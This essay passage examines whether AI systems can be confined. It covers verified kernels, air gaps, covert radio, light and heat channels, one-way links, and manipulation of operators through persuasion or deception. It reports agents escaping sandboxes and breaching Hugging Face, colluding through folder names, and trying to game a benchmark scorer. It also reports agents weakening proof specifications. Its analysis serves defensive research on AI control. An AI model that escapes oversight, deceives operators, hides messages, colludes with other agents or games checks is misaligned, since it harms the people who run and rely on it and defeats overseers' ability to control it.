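| Length of the proof | 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Processors | One | Eight |
| Start-up code and assembly | Assumed correct | Included |
| Devices that write directly to memory | Assumed harmless | Disk included |
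| Leaks of data between programs | Covered by later proofs, except for timing | Not covered |

Even if both researchers worked on nothing else, the xv6 proof took less than seven person-months, about a tenth of the six person-years that the seL4 team expected their next proof to need. The comparison is rough, because xv6 is a different system and the researchers could build on years of other people's work. But xv6 was not designed to be easy to verify, and its proof covers some things that the original seL4 proof assumed. When the researchers changed the kernel, the agents usually repaired the proofs in about 35 minutes, although most repairs were mechanical.

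The work also found 13 bugs. Eleven were in xv6 and its programs, one was in the official description of the processor, and one was in a tool for translating that description. The bug in the description would have let one processor revive a memory permission that another had just cancelled. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model of the whole computer with three existing implementations and found 35 discrepancies, many of them harmless. So even experts can easily get assumptions about hardware wrong, and they might not notice unless they compare them with a real machine.

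The missing guarantee about leaks is a serious gap in a system meant to box an AI. The xv6 proof shows that an untrusted program cannot corrupt the kernel, but it leaves open whether two programs can secretly pass data to each other, which is the problem Lampson wrote about.

AI is still much less reliable at building larger verified systems. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 collections of software. The best agent fully succeeded on 27 but could not prove any specification for the hardest ones. The agents tended to prove each statement separately instead of building general results they could reuse, and rewriting one part often broke proofs elsewhere.

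Getting the specification right also matters more when proofs are easier to produce. One example in *Vero* is a bank program with a rule that a new account must start with a balance of zero. On its own, this rule would allow a program that also empties every other account. The benchmark has many rules for each program to prevent such gaps, but some of its specifications still contained errors that human reviewers had missed.

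*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a similar problem in a large collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified. The proofs ruled out whole classes of defect, but other mistakes got through. In one program, the code for deriving cryptographic keys matched its specification, but the specification did not match the published standard. Ordinary tests and human reviewers had to catch such mistakes. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes the more general point that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not by itself made them easier to trust.

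An AI might even change the specification to make its own job easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that their agents sometimes did this early in the project, occasionally leaving a statement so weak that proving it would guarantee nothing. The researchers attributed this to confusion, and it became less of a problem when they kept the specifications in separate files that the agents were instructed not to change. An AI trying to leave an exploitable flaw could weaken the specification deliberately, so people have to read the final statement themselves. For xv6, this means reading about 4,600 lines of definitions, as well as the description of the processor. That is a lot to read carefully, but far less than the 1.6 million lines of proof.

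AI probably helps attackers more than defenders in large, old systems, which have many flaws and are slow to repair, but it probably helps defenders more in small, new ones. A box's software can be small and new, so the chance of making it correct is much better than when jbash and Darmani argued about it in 2022, though the hardware has not improved in the same way.

### What evidence would move each side

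The view that every box will leak would be less plausible if somebody built a verified box for a real AI and the best available AIs could not get out of it. For the test to be hard enough, the attackers would need the complete design, full control of everything inside the box and several months to try. Their failure would be stronger evidence than the failure of human testers, though a still better AI might succeed. That view would also be less plausible if engineers verified a processor together with its kernel, or proved that a system does not leak secrets through timing.

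People who trust proofs should become less confident if AIs keep finding ways around the assumptions. A single escape through Rowhammer might only mean that the builders bought the wrong memory, but repeated escapes from hardware chosen for its resistance would suggest that nobody can describe real machines accurately enough for the proofs to be reliable. Repeated escapes through badly written specifications would be just as worrying, because AI cannot yet decide for people what a specification should say.

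An escape through the verified part of seL4, on hardware that works correctly, would be the most surprising result. It would mean either that the proof checker had accepted a false proof or that the specification allowed something nobody had noticed in more than 15 years.

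## Whether an isolated machine stays isolated

An air gap complements a verified kernel because it still holds if a hardware fault lets the AI take over the whole machine. But people have to use and maintain the machine, and in doing so they carry things across the gap in both directions.

### What still crosses an air gap

Over a year, somebody will have to install updates, load new data and take away results. If a disk fails, a technician may bring in a laptop with diagnostic software and send the old disk back to its maker with data still on it. The machine's parts came from suppliers, any of whom could have tampered with them. The staff go home every evening, often carrying phones.

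Attackers have used most of these routes. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) mentions more than 25 reported pieces of malware aimed at highly secure or air-gapped networks. One of them, Agent.BTZ, spread on USB drives and reportedly reached classified US Department of Defense networks. Such attacks don't require a government. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), the security researcher Sella Nevo says that hackers drop USB sticks in an organisation's car park and wait for somebody to plug one in to find out whose it is. According to Nevo, this has happened at several US nuclear sites.

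In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted rules for an air-gapped network on which an AI company could train and run its best models. They want the network to withstand the most capable state attackers, but they still expect a lot to cross the gap. Outside data would wait in a separate area for automatic checks and human review. They concede, however, that nobody can yet reliably detect data designed to attack an AI. Buyers would inspect hardware, because an attacker at the factory could install a backdoor that bypasses every other defence.

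The network could also cover several sites joined by encrypted links. "Air-gapped" then describes the outer edge of a network that may contain thousands of machines, so an AI that broke out of its own machine could still move to others inside. The draft is mainly about thieves, spies and saboteurs, and leaves measures specific to an AI with bad aims to later versions.

### Stuxnet

The standard example of a crossed air gap is Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) discovered in 2010. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where the control computers had no internet connection. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel.

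The makers of Stuxnet infected a handful of Iranian companies that did industrial engineering work, and people probably then carried the worm into the Natanz plant on USB drives or laptops while doing their ordinary jobs. Because the makers could not count on sending the worm orders inside the plant, they built in everything it needed. It checked each computer for a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers and did little if it didn't find one. At the plant, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the staff recordings of normal readings. It may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

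Stuxnet got into isolated machines on USB drives, and a boxed AI could use the same kind of drive to get out. Suppose an operator copies test results to a USB stick every Friday and opens them on an office computer. An AI that controls the boxed machine could put malware on the stick to attack the office computer, and it would get a new chance every week.

The AI would be at a serious disadvantage compared with the makers of Stuxnet, who evidently knew the plant's equipment in detail. An AI in a box may not know what computer the stick will go into, and it will not find out why an attempt failed. Operators can make an escape harder by using a new blank disc each time and never bringing one back. They can also take out only plain text or numbers in a fixed format, or even print the results and scan them. These precautions take little effort for a page of results a week but are unworkable for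 a team that moves terabytes every day.

### Signals that leak through the gap

Even if nobody carries data out of an air-gapped machine, a program can send it out by varying the heat, sound, light or radio noise that the computer gives off. Researchers have spent years measuring how much data can leave this way. Guri, of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, has done much of this work.

In the RAMBO experiments, a program made a computer's memory give off radio signals that a receiver picked up at 1,000 bits per second from up to three metres away, with 2% to 4% of the bits wrong at that distance. At about a tenth of the speed, the signal reached seven metres without errors. *LED-it-GO* (2017) reports up to 4,000 bits per second from the small light that flickers when a hard drive is busy, if it is in view of a camera or sensor. Heat is far slower. In the BitWhisper experiment, one computer sent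 one to eight bits an hour to another 40 centimetres away by warming it.

In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) used the power supply of USB ports to send data. A charging phone received about one bit every four or five seconds, and someone who watched a USB mouse could read one bit per second. They also picked up a radio signal, but only with the antenna touching the cable.

The table gives an example of each kind, with the time it would take to send a 100-byte message and a terabyte of model files.

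| Kind of signal | Published rate | Receiver | 100-byte message | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 bits an hour | Computer 40 cm away | 4 days | 110 million years |
| USB power | 1 bit a second | Person or camera watching a mouse | 13 minutes | 250,000 years |
| Sound | 166 bits a second | Speakers or headphones used as microphones | 5 seconds | 1,500 years |
| Radio | 1,000 bits a second | Radio receiver within 3 m | 0.8 seconds | 250 years |
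| Current in the mains wiring | 1,000 bits a second | Sensor on the power line | 0.8 seconds | 250 years |
| Light | 4,000 bits a second | Camera or sensor in view of the drive light | 0.2 seconds | 63 years |

These results come from particular experiments, and faster channels may well exist. But the researchers chose favourable conditions. Guri tested ordinary desktop computers, and in a hall of thousands of machines, a receiver would have to pick out one machine's signal from the interference of all the others.

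Every channel in the table also requires the attacker to control a program on the isolated machine and to control or be able to watch a nearby receiver. Gaining control of a program is hard for a spy, but a boxed AI may already have it, at least if its operators let it run code, though the USB method also needs administrator rights.

The receiver is the harder part for an AI. A spy can park a van outside or infect an employee's phone before the malware starts sending. A new AI has no accomplice to do this unless it has recruited an operator or another copy of it is running somewhere with internet access. Operators can also remove most of the likely receivers. Thiergart and colleagues propose banning wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the rooms that hold the protected network, and putting the most sensitive machines in shielded racks.

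### Stealing the model and sending a message

A terabyte is a reasonable round figure for the files of a large model. It contains 8 trillion bits, so at 1,000 bits per second it would take

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 8 billion seconds ≈ 250 years

to leave. The model would be obsolete long before the thief had all of it. A message of 100 bytes contains only 800 bits and would take 0.8 seconds. Even if error correction tripled that, the message would be out before anyone could reach the plug.

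Slow leaks are therefore a minor worry for anyone trying to prevent theft of the whole model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that thieves can shrink the files first, but even at a tenth of their size, the files would take 25 years to leak. A thief may not need the whole model, though. If a company had made its model by slightly changing one that anyone can download, the changes might fit into 100 megabytes, which would take nine days to leak. A description of a secret training method could take a minute or two.

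The slow channels are fast enough for short messages. A hundred bytes can hold a password, a 128-bit key or an instruction such as "Copy the file on the grey drive to a computer with internet access and run it." An AI with an accomplice could do a great deal with one such message a day.

But an AI without an accomplice gains little from a hidden channel, because its permitted channel to the operator is much better. A 500-word reply carries about 3,000 bits to an operator who is paying attention. Hidden channels matter mostly when the operators have narrowed the permitted one to a few bits, or when the AI wants to send something the operators must not see.

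### One-way links and limits on outgoing data

Some organisations move data across an air gap with a *data diode*, a link that can carry data in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source but no detector at the sending end, and a detector but no light source at the receiving end. A software flaw cannot make data flow backwards, because the receiving end has no hardware to send it. The receiving end also cannot report lost data, so the sender has to transmit extra data to allow for errors.

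A diode that points into the box can deliver software updates and new data while letting nothing out, so the AI's answers need some other route, such as a screen. A diode that points out of the box can deliver answers and logs to the operators while letting nothing in. The AI could still send something harmful through it, but would never see a reply. Breaking into outside computers would then be much harder, since an intruder usually tries something, reads the response and adjusts. Fitting one diode in each direction brings back most of the danger if the machines outside forward whatever they receive.

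Another method limits how much data can leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic uses such limits. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce them, so that they hold even if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices.

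If a company wants the theft of a one-terabyte model to take at least a year, it must limit outgoing data to about 250,000 bits per second. A 500-word reply is about 24,000 bits as ordinary text, so the company could send roughly ten replies per second, or 900,000 a day. Compressing the text to one bit per character would raise that to about 7 million a day. Either limit is generous for a research team but far too low for a popular chatbot.

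*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a stricter arrangement for the most capable models, in which a weaker model outside the protected area writes the full answer and asks the stronger one questions that take only a few bits to answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also suggests letting a message out only in response to a request from outside, so that nothing inside can start a conversation.

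Bandwidth limits designed to prevent theft of a model's weights do almost nothing to stop short messages. At 250,000 bits per second, a 100-byte message takes about three milliseconds to send. A company could therefore protect its weights very well against theft and still have no effective box for an AI with bad aims.

### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they were not air-gapped, and the agents got out through the one permitted path.

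OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers, to find out how capable they were. The agents sometimes needed to install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, so OpenAI let them use an internal server running a program called Artifactory. This server fetched packages from the internet and kept copies. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the rest of the internet.

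OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that there had been warnings for weeks:

- On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the package server asking other agents for a file. More notes followed, and the server became an unofficial message board.
- By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team saw some of the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.
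- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced this to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents' heavy use brought the server down. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and rebuilt it.
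- On 7 July, the security tests resumed. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again, through a different flaw.

Some agents then worked out that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. They found Hugging Face passwords and access keys that users had accidentally made public, and between 11 and 13 July they used these, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to get further in. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

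Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by its monitoring system, where language models pick out serious alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

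On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July the two companies connected the cases. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The 19 July alert was internal, but it came six days after the intrusion had ended and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

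The sandboxes also failed to keep the agents apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board they used in July, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the messages were in folder names, the kind of leak through shared storage that Lampson described in 1973. A folder name is usually limited to about 255 characters, but that was enough for the agents to divide up work and share stolen passwords.

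The agents seem to have been pursuing higher scores rather than freedom for its own sake. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. Both companies at first thought that the agents were trying to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Either way, the incident resembles Babcock's Super Mario example, in which an AI breaks out to get a higher score.

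### What the incident shows about boxes

Some people see the incident as evidence that today's AIs are too good at finding flaws for ordinary confinement to be safe. Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, calls it a major security failure with implications far beyond one company or model. The software developer Simon Willison thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as a publicity stunt. He points out in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) that giving a sandbox access to a short list of package sites through a controlled server is now common. If so, many other companies have the same kind of weakness. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence.

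Others put more of the blame on the sandbox. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes a freely available model from 2025 could have done the same in most networks with the right software around it. Ptacek thinks the escape is surprising only to people who assumed OpenAI had more secure sandboxes. OpenAI's own account provides good support for this view. Many separate tests shared one password for the package server, and the company restarted the tests three days after agents crashed that server.

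The two views are compatible, and Schneier also thinks that many other models could have done it. If Ptacek is right, ordinary sandboxes are even less secure, because weaker AIs can get out of them too. But the incident is then weaker evidence about a box built carefully for the purpose. The package server was a large commercial program with many features, unlike the small, verified kernel that the engineers recommend.

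The engineers have more trouble answering the warnings. Their case relies heavily on detection, since an AI caught after a failed attempt does not get many more. Detection works only if the operators then stop the AI. OpenAI's staff caught agents misbehaving several times and either let the tests continue or patched the server and started again. Each time they had an innocent explanation, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. Under OpenAI's tightened rules, staff should now pause an experiment if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company believes its new monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

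An air gap around the research network would very probably have protected Hugging Face, which the agents reached over the internet, but it would not have protected OpenAI. On 19 July, in separate activity, agents took control of machines in OpenAI's own research systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of those machines were in a commercial cloud, but agents could do much the same on an isolated network of many connected computers.

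### Why research clusters stay connected

OpenAI did not have an air gap, which might have kept the agents away from Hugging Face. The company says that some of its research tasks needed web browsing or new packages, and that its controls balanced security against usefulness as it understood the threat at the time. When OpenAI described its security plans in 2024, The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* noted that a model customers use must also be online, but this does not explain why a model under test should be.

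Packages are a small problem in principle. A company could copy everything its researchers are likely to need onto the isolated network and bring in additions through an inward-pointing diode. Even if the agents attacked the package server, they couldn't reach the internet through it. But a researcher who needs something new would have to wait for somebody to check it and bring it in. With thousands of experiments running at once, this could cause a lot of delay.

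Training causes more difficulty. Developers may train one model across several data centres, which have to exchange huge amounts of data. The rules that Thiergart and colleagues propose would keep each store of protected weights in a single building and cap the data that leaves it. Anything above the cap would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training across several sites infeasible, and mention a speculative alternative in which disks are carried between sites once a day.

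Holden Karnofsky, who has argued for much stronger security at AI companies, described air-gapped networks and the other rules for top-secret information as "incredibly painful" in the 80,000 Hours collection. OpenAI said in its first statement after the incident that even its new controls, which were milder, came "at the cost of research velocity". SecurityWeek reports that the incident, together with tests of the hacking ability of a forthcoming model, led to a two-week pause in some of its training.

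OpenAI still did not choose a complete air gap. It now bars its riskiest experiments from reaching the internet directly or through other systems, but they can use a service that holds stored copies of web pages if a task requires it. Other research can sometimes use the same service to fetch live pages. These rules are much stricter than before, but they still allow a path through software, which is safe only if the software has no flaw that an agent can find.

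These difficulties make an air gap inconvenient for a whole research operation, but not impossible. Thiergart and colleagues, who worked with security staff from several AI companies, want developers to have the option of such a network by 2028 or 2029. A box for testing a single finished model would be much easier to isolate, because it doesn't need new packages every hour or a connection to other data centres, but it would still need people. The draft standard would require the highest level of vetting for anyone entering the most sensitive rooms unescorted, and would require two people to be there together. It expresses doubt that a private company can vet staff well enough on its own, and suggests that governments may have to help.

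## Whether the operators can be manipulated

Vetting may show whether somebody is likely to betray an employer, but an honest operator can also let an AI out. Someone operating an isolated machine could do so because they were persuaded or deceived, or because they made a routine mistake.

In *persuasion*, the operator knows that an action will free the AI and does it anyway. For example, an operator who works alone on night shifts might come to believe that the AI is a suffering prisoner, and connect a phone to the machine to give the AI internet access.

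In *deception*, the operator misunderstands what the action does. For example, the AI might write malware to a disk and then report that the disk is failing. A technician would then send the disk back to its manufacturer, thinking this was routine maintenance.

An operator may make a *mistake* without any message from the AI. Suppose the rules say that results must leave the room on a new blank disc, but an operator in a hurry uses an old USB stick and opens it on an office computer. If the AI has already put malware on the stick, the malware can reach the office computer without the AI doing anything more.

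A defence against persuasion may do nothing against deception, because a person who would refuse every plea to release an AI might still be tricked into posting the disk. Babcock and colleagues warn that the actions that free an AI can look harmless, especially to people who do not know why it matters what they plug in. They also note that employees might deliberately release an AI for ideological reasons, without its encouragement.

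The 2015 escape from the Clinton Correctional Facility in New York involved persuasion, deception and carelessness. Prisoners persuaded a supervisor in the tailor shop to smuggle in hacksaw blades. She hid them in frozen meat, and an officer who said he did not know about the blades took the meat in without putting it through the metal detector. State investigators also found that staff had often skipped bag searches and night-time checks.

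### The AI-box role-plays

The best-known evidence about persuasion comes from games in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and a volunteer played its gatekeeper. The first two gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, both let the AI out, though they would have received $10 and $20 respectively for keeping it in.

Yudkowsky then wrote down rules for future games:

- The players chat by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can refuse for any reason, or for none.
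- The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer bribes or make threats outside the game.
- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count. Neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.
- There is one gatekeeper, who has full authority to free the AI and may not consult anybody else.
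- The AI player decides how any test turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both players assume that the cure works.
- The players reveal only the result unless both agree to say more.

These rules test persuasion and leave out deception and mistakes, which a real AI might find easier to exploit.

Yudkowsky played three more games after people began to offer him thousands of dollars if he could get them to release the AI. He won one and lost two.

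Other people have had mixed results too. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning as the AI in 2013 against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. Two more gatekeepers then paid $300 each to play and promised another $750 if they lost. According to *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, both held out, one for two and a half hours and the other for five. Tuxedage's stated record of three wins and three losses seems to include games played as the gatekeeper.

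In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes giving in after about four hours, despite having thought it impossible to lose. The players had no money at stake and lived together, so the AI player knew the gatekeeper well. In *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player reports losing to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

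Justin Corwin's set of games is the largest but gets the least attention. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, he played 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself, and got out in many but not all of them.

### What the games can show

Most of the transcripts are secret. In the mailing-list reply *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that he did not want people to read one and say, "I wouldn't have been convinced by that." Those people might be right about that argument and still give in to another.

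Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking why a gatekeeper gave in. Some people suspect that gatekeepers agreed to lose because a win for the AI would draw attention to the dangers of AI. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky denies having bribed anyone. Other people read some of the logs from Tuxedage's games and confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

Players rarely publish their logs, but pinkgothic published one from a game the AI won, with the gatekeeper's consent, in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015). The gatekeeper had put the AI's chances at 0%. Part of the log is missing, and the players reconstructed it from memory. One reader commented that they would never do what this gatekeeper did if they were worried about an unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky had predicted this reaction. The reader still expected somebody to let such an AI out.

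If the reports are honest, the games do show that failing to imagine a persuasive argument is poor evidence that none exists. People often say that nothing an AI could type would make them release it, because they cannot imagine what it would say. Yudkowsky wrote in another message from 2002 that the point of the games was to show that this is wrong. Several gatekeepers were just as sure of themselves and lost to a person of ordinary intelligence.

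But we can learn almost nothing from the games about how often operators would give in. The players volunteered, and people are more likely to write about a surprising result than a dull one. Suppose the AI wins 10 of 200 games, or 5%. If players publish every win but only a tenth of the 190 losses, readers will see 10 wins and 19 losses, and may conclude that the AI wins about a third of the time.

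The gatekeepers also knew that they were not releasing anything dangerous, so real operators would have much stronger reasons to refuse. Having more to lose may have helped some gatekeepers resist. Both of Yudkowsky's losses came in the games with larger sums at stake, and Tuxedage lost both games in which the gatekeeper stood to lose $750. But these are only four games, and Tuxedage's last opponent had also prepared by reading about earlier ones.

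A gatekeeper also cannot stop to think, whereas a real operator could go home, sleep and ask a colleague. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to consider, the AI player can announce that a week has passed and carry on. This difference might matter a lot, because after "a fair bit of thought", SoundLogic no longer stood by the decision to release the AI.

On the other hand, the AI players were human and had only a few hours. Datawitch found four hours exhausting and asked what it would be like to face a far cleverer opponent in an eight-hour shift every day.

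### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence about how persuasive AI is. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They *preregistered* the experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data, which makes failures hard to hide.

In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text chat with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

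| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results were about one point better with coaching, a difference that could be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues found nobody among the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments who reliably matched the AI.

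In the fourth experiment, participants had a chat and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage probably came from how much it wrote and how fast. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

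Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People were very bad at noticing when a persuader made things up.

Most of the effect faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

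### From an opinion to a broken rule

A shift of 13 points is a lot for a quarter of an hour, but an operator may start much further from agreement. If an operator rates "I should connect this machine to the internet" at 2 out of 100, a 13-point shift would bring the rating to 15, and the operator would still refuse. Some people change their minds much more than the average, though. Among people who had opposed a policy beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

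Participants also risk nothing by changing an answer in a survey. An operator knows that the AI may be trying to get out, and may lose their job and endanger other people by breaking a rule. The donation was a real action, but participants gave at most £1, which they had just received, and no rule forbade it. So the experiments show that AI can be more persuasive than experts, but not that it can persuade a trained operator to open a box.

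In other ways, operators may be more exposed than the participants were. They would talk to the same AI for months and might come to rely on its answers. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last or grow. Their results on false claims are also a bad sign for operators, because an AI that can get them to believe a lie about a failing disk does not have to change their minds about whether to free it.

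In *phishing*, a common form of this kind of deception, an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which language models looked people up online and wrote phishing emails to them. When the AI worked without human help, 54% of recipients clicked the link. Emails by human experts did equally well, while the click rate for ordinary spam was 12%.

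The experiment had only about a hundred participants, and clicking a link is a much smaller lapse than letting an AI out of its box. The models used were also far weaker than those of late 2026. An operator can treat every message from the AI as suspect, whereas an office worker has to pick out one bad message from hundreds of honest ones. But operators can't delete a strange message unread, as an office worker can, because their job is to read what the AI writes.

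The closest thing to a real case of persuasion happened at Google in 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer testing a chatbot called LaMDA, came to believe it was sentient. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* recounts that Lemoine made confidential information about LaMDA public, invited a lawyer to represent it, complained about Google to a member of the House Judiciary Committee, and lost his job. LaMDA was probably not trying to cause any of this.

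Lemoine was one tester, and he did not release the model. But his case shows that someone a company trusts with an AI can break the company's rules for the AI's sake, even when the AI is much weaker than today's.

A better experiment would give the operators real work to do. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* proposes a contest in which a "researcher" earns points for getting scientific answers from an "AI" played by a team of persuasion experts, and loses many points if the AI escapes. Yudkowsky suggested a version in which several gatekeepers have to agree to let the AI out, and another in which the AI can win by trickery. Either version would be closer to a real box than the original game.

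### How small risks add up

Even a very reliable operator may not be reliable enough if the AI gets many chances. Suppose that each conversation has a 1% chance of a lapse, meaning that an operator does something that lets the AI out. The chance of at least one lapse in 300 conversations is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Five operators who each have three conversations a day with the AI will have 300 in four working weeks. If the AI has a 0.1% chance of manipulating the operator in each conversation, the chance that it succeeds at least once is still about 26%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a success rate of no more than about one in 6,000 conversations. No experiment has come close to measuring a rate that low.

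The calculation assumes that the AI tries every time and that nobody notices. Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out that persuasion may fail and that a failed attempt may expose the AI. If the operators report 10% of attempts and the company then switches the AI off permanently, the total chance of a lapse falls to about 9%, as in the earlier example of repeated escape attempts.

This argument works well against crude attempts. An AI that asks to be let out and promises a reward has told its operators what it wants. But operators wouldn't recognize many other attempts. If a technician tests the disk that the AI reported as failing and finds nothing wrong, the obvious explanation is that the AI made a mistake, as AIs often do. An AI could also spend weeks learning which operator is lonely or careless without asking for anything. If the operators report only 1% of attempts, the total chance that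 one of them lapses is about 50%.

An operator who has started to sympathise with the AI may not report this sympathy. Having someone else review the conversations would be safer, but the reviewer would also have to read the AI's words and could be manipulated too.

### Screening and training the operators

Babcock and colleagues think manipulation is in one respect easier to guard against with a boxed AI than in an ordinary office, because only a few people need to deal with the AI directly. Their employer can choose and train them carefully, whereas a large company has to protect thousands of employees from fraud. Babcock and colleagues add that these few people may face extremely clever trickery.

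It is not clear whom to choose as an operator. Confidence is, if anything, a bad sign, since pinkgothic's gatekeeper and Datawitch were both certain they would win, and both lost. Tuxedage's last opponent, who held out, concluded that resisting has little to do with most forms of intelligence.

Training may help people to recognise particular tricks. The same gatekeeper said there was a large chance they would have given in without Tuxedage's detailed posts about earlier games. Fraud training similarly teaches staff that a bank never asks for a password by phone. But a cleverer AI may use a trick that the training does not cover, and an operator who has passed the course may become overconfident.

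Simple rules are probably more useful to operators than skill in argument. An operator who is forbidden to connect a device for any reason does not have to work out what is wrong with the AI's latest argument for doing so. Tuxedage similarly advises gatekeepers to decide beforehand not to release the AI, whatever happens.

A compulsory delay would help prevent decisions that people regret the next day. If nobody can change the box until 48 hours after requesting the change, the operator has time to calm down and talk to others. The AI may claim there is an emergency, so the company should decide in advance which emergencies justify an exception, preferably allowing none that depend on the AI's word.

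### Requiring several people to agree

Adding people can make a box either safer or more dangerous. Suppose that three people each have a 20% chance of yielding to the AI. If any one of them can open the box alone, the chance that somebody does is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

If all three have to approve, and each decides independently, the chance is only

0.2³ = 0.8%.

People who read the same words may not decide independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI finds one argument that sways all three together. Otherwise, they decide independently as before. The chance that all three approve is then

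5% + 95% × 0.8% ≈ 5.8%,

which is about seven times as high. More approvers would hardly help, because even with a hundred of them the chance would still be 5%.

Deception is especially likely to sway all the approvers at once. If the AI falsely reports that a cooling pump is about to fail, all three may read the report and reasonably reach the same conclusion. They are better protected if one of them inspects the pump and another decides whether to approve changes without reading anything the AI wrote. Approvers should also not know how the others have voted, since people agree more readily when two colleagues already have.

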